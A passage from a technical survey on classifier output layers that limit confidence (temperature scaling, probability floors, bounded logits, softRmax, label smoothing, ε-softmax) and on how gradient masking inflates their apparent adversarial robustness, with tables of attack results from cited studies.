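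| PWWS | 21.36 | 31.49 |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11 | 35.18 |

Accuracy under attack rose by 3 to 14 points, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 4.7 points at T = 200, but all four attacks became less successful. High temperature also helped when combined with adversarial training, except that a network trained on DeepWordBug examples became less accurate against that attack, falling from 37.4% to 36.4%.

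Why this works is unclear. Raina and colleagues suggest that a high temperature pushes the logits further apart, so that an attack has to move them further, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. This cannot be the whole reason, because multiplying every logit by ten also pushes them apart and makes no input harder to attack, so the decision boundary must have moved.

This evidence is much better than raw accuracy under attack, but it is limited because the tests used heuristic word and character attacks after ordinary calibration, without the stronger temperature search. A real gain of about ten points under PWWS seems likely, far less than the 39 points that changing the temperature at test time appeared to give.

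### Recalibrating a classifier with a floor

The robustmax also saturates, so failed attacks on it need the same check. The failures of the unlimited Carlini–Wagner attack on the Gaussian process hybrid are the third warning sign on the list. Changing the temperature is not enough here, because the floor hides differences that later rescaling cannot recover.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes uses uniform mixing with ε = 0.01, and its softmax gives two wrong classes probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. The first is a thousand times more likely, and an attacker can use that difference to choose a target class. After mixing, the two probabilities are 0.0010010 and 0.0010000, and applying a temperature of 10 brings them even closer together. If the evaluator subtracts the floor before applying the temperature, the first class remains about twice as likely as the second. An evaluator with access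 to the logits can apply the temperature to them directly, without the subtraction.

The hybrid has no logits, but the uncertainty in its scores can act as a temperature. The two-class formula from earlier is P = Φ(d/s), where d is the lead in mean score and s is the standard deviation of that lead. If d is 8 and s is 1, P rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the evaluator sets s to 8 during the search, P falls to 0.84 and responds to small changes in the image, while the prediction stays the same. With more classes and unequal variances, changing s could alter the prediction, so the evaluator has to confirm each adversarial image on the original hybrid.

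### Further tests

**Use a margin loss that ignores scale.** An attack on the gap between logits avoids the softmax, but the size of the gap still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divide one gap by another:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the ratio is −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged but increases the plain gap from 3 to 30. Croce and Hein tested their version of PGD on 43 networks. Average robust accuracy under the attack was 54.0% with log loss, 49.5% with the plain gap and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the plain gap overstated robust accuracy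 by up to 21 points compared with DLR.

An attack can still be weak when its loss ignores the scale of the logits. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) studied a CIFAR-10 network that never gave any class a probability above 0.51. The network's accuracy was 52% under an attack on log loss, 48% with the plain gap and 21% with DLR. The paper's own loss, which rescales the logits and adds noise to encourage the attack to try different wrong classes, reduced accuracy to 8%.

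A floor can also stop DLR from working if the evaluator computes it from the output probabilities. When all the wrong classes sit at the floor, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the ratio stays at −1 whatever the attack does. The evaluator has to compute DLR from the scores before the floor is applied.

Images or texts that fool an undefended substitute network may also fool the defended one, and masked gradients cannot prevent this. For uniform mixing, the same network without the floor is a perfect substitute because it makes identical predictions. A separately trained substitute is less reliable. When Raina and colleagues tried PWWS examples made for the normal DeBERTa on the DDi network, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. This exposed a problem, but recalibration lowered accuracy further, to about 23%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing a substitute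 as similar as possible to the defended model and using examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

One way to check apparent robustness is to run a hard-label attack, which observes only the predicted class. Many other gradient-free attacks rely on the model's confidence, so a saturated output can stop them, as it stopped PWWS. Temperature and uniform mixing leave the predicted class unchanged, so a hard-label attack works equally well with or without them. One example is the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Hard-label attacks need many more queries, however, so failure after only a few queries is weak evidence of robustness.

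Increasing the size of the allowed change can reveal whether an attack is failing. If each pixel can move by half of its range, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier has to give that image a single label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. A higher measured accuracy means the attack is failing. With no size limit, an attack should fool the classifier on every image.

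A defence can pass all of the standard checks even when its apparent robustness comes from masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. Averaging worked because it countered the specific way the defence disturbed the gradient. For a robustmax or any other saturating output, the equivalent test is to attack the scores that enter the output layer.

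## Other output layers that limit confidence: bounded logits, softRmax and smoothed labels

A softmax also has a probability floor if the differences between its logits are bounded, even without uniform mixing or an all-or-nothing rule. Researchers have tried several other output layers and training targets that discourage extreme confidence, often hoping to resist adversarial attacks as well, but not all of these bound the loss.

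### Bounded logits

Suppose every logit stays between −B and B, and the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T. A class gets its lowest possible probability when its own logit is −B and all the others are B. That probability is

e^(−B/T) / (e^(−B/T) + (K − 1)e^(B/T)) = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(2B/T)).

Reversing the signs gives the highest possible probability, 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2B/T)). The table shows both for ten classes and T = 1.

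| B | Floor probability | Loss ceiling | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000005 | 12.2 | 0.9996 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 8.2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 6.2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 4.2 | 0.45 |

Bounded logits do bound the loss, but a useful floor lowers the maximum confidence more than it does with uniform mixing. With a floor of 0.002, the maximum is 0.86, compared with 0.98 for uniform mixing.

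*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) limits the size of logits for a different reason. Earlier studies had found that networks with small logits tended to resist attacks better. The simplest way to guarantee small logits is to pass the network's raw scores, or pre-logits, through a bounded function and multiply the result by a constant γ. With tanh, every logit then lies between −γ and γ.

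Tanh did not help. It approaches 1 and −1 without reaching them, so a network trained on ordinary labels can always lower its loss a little by making its pre-logits larger. Kanai and colleagues proved that if a network can produce any output for each training image, the best pre-logits are infinite. Two images with different labels may then have pre-logits that are arbitrarily far apart, so a small change to an image can have a huge effect on them. In tests on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255, tanh networks with small logits but large pre-logits were still vulnerable to PGD. (Tuna and colleagues had much better results with tanh, but they scaled up the pre-logits after training, which made the gradients vanish.)

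The replacement, which they named the bounded logit function (BLF), looks like tanh but has a peak and a trough:

g(z) = 2(zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²) − 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

It reaches about 1.2 at z = 2.4, then falls back towards 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the pre-logits are 2.4 for the correct class and −2.4 for the others, and pushing them further would not reduce it. In the experiments, the largest pre-logits did settle near 2.4 for every value of γ tested.

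With BLF, B is 1.2γ. On CIFAR-10, Kanai and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1, which limits confidence to 0.12, to 1.2, which limits it to 0.66. They did not measure calibration, but one of these networks classified 94.6% of clean images correctly with confidence of at most 0.66, so its expected calibration error must have been at least 0.28. They also tried learning γ, but training increased it to reduce the loss, and the gain in robustness disappeared.

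The next table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. SPSA estimates gradients from the loss at nearby inputs, and the Square Attack uses random search. Auto-PGD is Croce and Hein's version of PGD. The targeted version uses their DLR loss, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

| Attack | Ordinary | Smoothed labels | BLF | Ordinary, adversarial training | Smoothed labels, adversarial training | BLF, adversarial training |
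|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.3 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| Square Attack | 0.3 | 27.6 | 31.7 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| Auto-PGD on log loss | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.2 |

Kanai and colleagues took the Square Attack results as evidence that small logits do more than mask gradients. But when the model had no adversarial training, the targeted attack succeeded on essentially every image, so the 31.7% shows only that 5,000 random queries were too few to find the adversarial examples.

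With adversarial training, BLF's lead over the ordinary network shrinks from 2.9 points under Auto-PGD on log loss to 0.1 under the targeted attack. On a larger network, it goes from 2.8 points ahead to 0.6 behind. Smoothed labels keep a lead of 1.5 points on ResNet-18, but that may be because the researchers picked the best of five settings for each attack, with one training run per setting and no separate validation set, while the ordinary network had no such setting to tune.

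BLF did better on MNIST. With changes of up to 0.15 and no adversarial training, it raised accuracy under the targeted attack from 27.7% to 38.6% on one network and from 44.2% to 57.0% on another. Some of the gain therefore remained under the paper's strongest attack, although on the first network the gain measured with Auto-PGD on log loss was four times as large.

BLF's shape could also misdirect an attack, because beyond the peak a higher pre-logit gives a lower logit. To check, Kanai and colleagues temporarily replaced BLF with tanh, ran PGD, and tested the resulting images on the original network. The swap made the attack stronger only when the network had no adversarial training and the changes to the images were larger than 10/255. BLF's shape is therefore not the main reason PGD failed, but the targeted attack shows that PGD was still missing adversarial examples.

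### Polynomial tails: softRmax

In *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, Wang and Loog (2022) changed how the output layer turns logits into probabilities and left the logits unbounded. They based their layer, softRmax, on a derivation of the softmax.

Treat the K logits as the coordinates of a point z. Give each class k a Gaussian distribution with unit variance, centred at the point e_k, whose k-th coordinate is 1 and whose other coordinates are 0. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class k proportional to

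exp(−‖z − e_k‖²/2) = exp(z_k) · exp(−(‖z‖² + 1)/2).

The second factor is the same for every class, so it cancels and leaves the softmax. Because a Gaussian falls off quickly, the class with the nearest centre can be vastly more probable than the others when z is far from all the centres.

SoftRmax replaces the Gaussian with the inverse of the squared distance, which falls off much more slowly:

p_k = ‖z − e_k‖^(−2) / (‖z − e₁‖^(−2) + … + ‖z − e_K‖^(−2)).

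Each squared distance equals ‖z‖² − 2z_k + 1. As z moves away from the centres, ‖z‖² grows faster than any single logit, so the ratio between any two distances approaches 1 and every class's probability approaches 1/K. The class with the highest logit always has the nearest centre, so softRmax and softmax predict the same class for the same logits.

The loss grows without bound near a wrong class's centre. The next table is for ten classes. Class 1 has the logit shown and the others have a logit of 0. The last two columns give the log loss if class 2 is correct.

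| Logit of class 1 | Confidence in class 1, softmax | Same, softRmax | Log loss, softmax | Log loss, softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.37 | 2.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.9995 | 2.46 | 9.89 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 2.46 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.12 | 10.00 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 0.10 | 100.00 | 2.30 |

At a small distance d from the wrong centre, the loss is about log(2/d²), which grows without limit as d shrinks, so softRmax has no probability floor. It limits confidence at extreme logits, but it can assign a class a probability of 1 at that class's centre, which is where training pushes the class's images. An altered image that lands at the wrong centre is therefore misclassified with high confidence.

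The formula was inspired by the Cauchy distribution, which has 1 plus the squared distance in its denominator. Keeping the 1 would have bounded the loss, but with centres this close together, it would also have kept confidence below 0.3 for ten classes.

### Does softRmax resist attacks?

Wang and Loog trained networks that differed only in the output layer. On clean CIFAR-10 images, both had an accuracy of 80.3%. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. Ingendaa (2024) repeated the tests with a pretrained network in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University that Loog supervised. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks receive standardised pixel values, so the attack sizes are not directly comparable with those on a scale from 0 to 1.

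| Attack | Softmax, original | SoftRmax, original | Softmax, thesis | SoftRmax, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, size 0.1 | 17.62 | 49.93 | 25.57 | 59.92 |
| BIM, size 0.1, 10 steps | 10.39 | 44.25 | 6.32 | 50.97 |
| BIM, size 0.1, 50 steps | – | – | 0.57 | 26.28 |
| BIM, size 0.3, 10 steps | 4.83 | 18.11 | 0.60 | 21.76 |

The gains look large in both studies, but they did not carry over to every dataset. On MNIST, softRmax raised accuracy under BIM at size 0.1 from 53% to 70% in the original study but lowered it from 92% to 59% in the thesis.

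Wang and Loog give two reasons for the gains. First, an attack designed to raise the loss may push an image into the region where all the probabilities are nearly equal, which raises the loss to about log K without changing the predicted class. Second, the margin around the decision boundary is wider. A softmax network can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights, but doing this in a softRmax network makes the outputs overshoot the class centres, so training is more likely to move the boundary away from the data.

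The softRmax paper argues that softRmax does not mask gradients, because its loss surface is smooth and rises steadily towards the outer region, without local traps that stop an attack. This is a narrow definition of masking, since a smooth loss surface can hide adversarial examples just as well as a rough one if its gradients lead the attack away from them. Something similar probably happened with the Gaussian process hybrid, when FGSM pushed images away from the training data.

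Wang and Loog's experimental evidence is mixed. They ran BIM for many more steps and found that the softRmax network's accuracy levelled off well above the softmax network's. They also made adversarial images on a substitute network and found that these did less damage than a direct attack, as is normal. But their third method, the average-sample attack, did more damage to the softRmax network than the direct targeted attack on eight of the ten MNIST digits. It moves each pixel up or down according to the difference between the average images of the true class and a target class, and uses no gradients or other knowledge of the network. Wang and Loog read this result as proof that the outer region protects the network. It also means that the direct attack missed adversarial examples that a much cruder method could find.

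The pattern is clearer in the thesis. This table shows percentage accuracy under three attacks that push images towards a chosen wrong class. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Output layer | Direct attack (white-box) | Images from a substitute network (black-box) | Average-sample attack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax | 58.17 | 84.05 | 92.73 |
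| MNIST | SoftRmax | 82.52 | 85.50 | 82.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Softmax | 11.70 | 62.10 | 78.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SoftRmax | 42.24 | 59.40 | 74.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 12.30 | 44.09 | 82.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | SoftRmax | 50.57 | 41.18 | 82.15 |

On CIFAR-10, softRmax gains 38 points when the attack uses the softRmax network's own gradients, but loses three when the adversarial images come from a substitute network. The substitute's images also lower the softRmax network's accuracy more than the direct attack does, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Most of the apparent gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from gradients that misdirect the attack.

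Ingendaa concludes that softRmax helps only against white-box attacks, but does not attribute this to masking. His main experimental reason is that softRmax kept 26% accuracy under a 50-step BIM attack, while softmax kept less than 1%. However, softRmax kept 51% after ten steps, so the ten-step attack was far from converging, and the 50-step attack may have been too.

The best evidence for a real gain comes from DeepFool, which works on the logits and so bypasses the softRmax formula. On CIFAR-10, Ingendaa found that DeepFool had to change images about five times as much, relative to the size of the image, to fool the softRmax network. However, DeepFool uses a linear approximation, so it may miss closer adversarial examples when the boundary is curved.

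That seems to have happened on MNIST. DeepFool's average change there was 0.193 for softRmax and 0.153 for softmax. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, reversed the order, needing 0.104 for softRmax and 0.132 for softmax. It ran on 500 images, and DeepFool ran on 10,000. The Boundary Attack was too slow to complete on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where softRmax's gains under DeepFool were largest. A targeted attack on the gap between logits, with many random starts, would be a practical way to test whether any of that gain is real.

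### Smoothed labels

Label smoothing changes the training targets instead of the output layer. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. With K classes and a smoothing weight α, the target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the labelled class and α/K for each of the others. For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

This is the same formula as uniform mixing, applied to the labels. The training loss is

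−(t₁ log p₁ + … + t_K log p_K),

where t_k is the target for class k. It is lowest when the output equals the target, so training draws every probability towards at least α/K. Nothing enforces that minimum, though. On a new image, the softmax can still give the correct class a probability close to zero, and the log loss is unbounded.

The training loss is unbounded too. Suppose one logit is 40 and the other nine are 0. If the labelled class is one of the nine, the loss is 40 with ordinary labels, 39.6 with smoothed labels and 4.6 with uniform mixing at the same weight. If the labelled class has the high logit, smoothing raises the loss from 0 to 3.6, so it penalises extreme confidence even when the prediction is right.

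When the network is almost certain that a label is wrong, the mixing model nearly removes that example's influence. Smoothing keeps most of it, with a gradient of size 0.91 on the labelled class's logit, compared with 1 in ordinary training.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proposed label smoothing as a defence that takes little compute, and showed that it is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary log loss. They define standard smoothing as spreading α over the other classes only, which makes the penalty α times the gap between the labelled class's logit and the average logit of the other classes. They also tried giving all of α to the lowest-scoring class or to the second-highest-scoring class, and dividing it among the wrong classes so that those with lower scores got more.

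Label smoothing appeared to protect well against some attacks. On MNIST, with a small convolutional network and pixel changes of up to 0.4, BIM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Standard smoothing with α of only 0.005 kept accuracy at 81.5%, compared with 49.8% for an adversarially trained network. But accuracy was 81.7% when pixel changes were limited to 0.2, so doubling the limit barely helped the attack, which had probably got stuck. Heavier smoothing did worse, with 16.5% accuracy at α = 0.4.

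Goibert and Dohmatob also used DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack with no limit on the size of the change, so any remaining accuracy means the attack failed to find a change that would fool the model. Standard label smoothing raised accuracy under Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 from 1.5% to 15.9%, but according to a footnote, the attack ran for too few iterations on that dataset, and more would have broken the models.

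A year later, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested smoothing against a wider range of attacks. They used a large CIFAR-10 network and chose α = 0.9 because it worked best against PGD. This α sets the targets to only 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each other class. The logits they measured had a total range of about 0.8, which fits these targets. A network that is right 95% of the time with a confidence near 0.19 has an expected calibration error of about 0.76.

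The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of standard adversarial training, for pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothed labels | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD on log loss, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD on the logit gap, 20 steps | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| PGD on the logit gap to each wrong class, 18 restarts | 25.02 | 50.34 |
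| Auto-PGD on log loss | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| PGD on the logit gap, 20 restarts from varied starting points | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD images from an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Under the usual PGD test, label smoothing seemed to beat adversarial training by more than 20 points. With better starting points, the attack fooled the smoothed network on almost every image. Adversarial images crafted against an ordinary network fooled it nearly as often, without using the smoothed network's gradients.

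Attacking the logit gap made almost no difference here. That attack gets around a floor added after training, but smoothing changes the weights, so the gradients of the logits can lead an attack to a point where it stops making progress. Saturation does not explain this result, because the logits were very close together. Fu and colleagues suggest that smoothing moves the decision boundary points further apart along the attack's path, but they say they have not found the underlying reason. A test of any output layer used during training therefore needs many starting points and transferred images, as well as a loss based on logits.

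Smoothed labels also failed against the targeted attack used by Kanai and colleagues, with 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. As with BLF, they helped somewhat on MNIST, raising the smaller network's accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.

Combining smoothing with adversarial training has not consistently helped either. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an experiment that added images labeled by another classifier to CIFAR-10. Smoothing those labels reduced robust accuracy, even though it should have softened the classifier's mistakes. The reduction had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

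### ε-softmax

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed the layer in *ε-Softmax* to make outputs more extreme, as a way of tolerating wrong training labels. It computes an ordinary softmax, adds a number m to the highest probability and divides everything by m + 1. With m = 9, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The ε is the greatest possible distance between the output and the nearest vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, not a small probability mixed into the output. For K classes, this distance is √(1 − 1/K)/(m + 1), or 0.095 with ten classes and m = 9.

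The layer has no probability floor. It divides the probability of every class except the top one by m + 1, so probabilities near zero get even smaller. When the top class is wrong, the log loss is higher than the softmax's by log(m + 1), which is 2.3 in this example.

It resists wrong labels by shrinking the gradient for labels that match the network's prediction, whereas uniform mixing shrinks it for labels to which the network gives a very low probability. When the label matches, the gradient is multiplied by p/(p + m), where p is the softmax probability of the label. At p = 0.5 and m = 9, only about 5% of the gradient remains. When the label doesn't match, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues compare this to stopping training early, because the network learns the easy, mostly correct labels first, and the reduced gradient then does little to raise its confidence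 further or make it memorise the wrong ones.

They also prove that nearly one-hot outputs make a loss tolerant of label noise, provided that similar outputs always have similar losses when summed over all possible labels. Ordinary log loss does not meet that condition near zero. Probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² are almost identical, but their log losses differ by 13.8. Applying the theorem to log loss would require keeping the probabilities away from zero, which a floor does.

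### The designs compared

The last column of this table lists the strongest kind of attack tried on each design in the studies covered here, whether or not the design withstood it. "Graded" means the output can show different degrees of confidence for different inputs.

| Design | Floor probability | Loss bounded? | Graded probabilities? | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a changed temperature | None | No | Yes | Carlini–Wagner on logits; word attacks after a temperature search |
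| Uniform mixing | ε/K | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Robustmax on a Gaussian process | β/(K − 1) | Yes | Only through uncertainty in the scores | Carlini–Wagner on output probabilities, default settings |
| Logistic-softmax | None | No | Yes | None found |
| Floor relative to an older network | e^(−H) times the old probability | Only the increase over the old loss | Yes | None found |
| Sigmoid before the softmax | 1/(1 + (K − 1)e) | Yes | Yes, with a low maximum | Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool |
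| Tanh before the softmax, γ = 1 | 1/(1 + (K − 1)e²) | Yes | Yes, with a low maximum | PGD with 100 steps; Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool |
| BLF before the softmax | About 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(2.4γ)) | Yes, if γ is fixed | Yes, with a maximum set by γ | Targeted Auto-PGD with five restarts |
| SoftRmax | None | No, infinite at a wrong class's centre | Yes | Boundary Attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST; 50-step BIM and DeepFool on CIFAR-10 |
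| Label smoothing | Only in the training targets | No | Yes | Targeted Auto-PGD; PGD with 20 varied restarts |
| ε-softmax | None | No | Yes, but close to 0 or 1 when m is large | None found |
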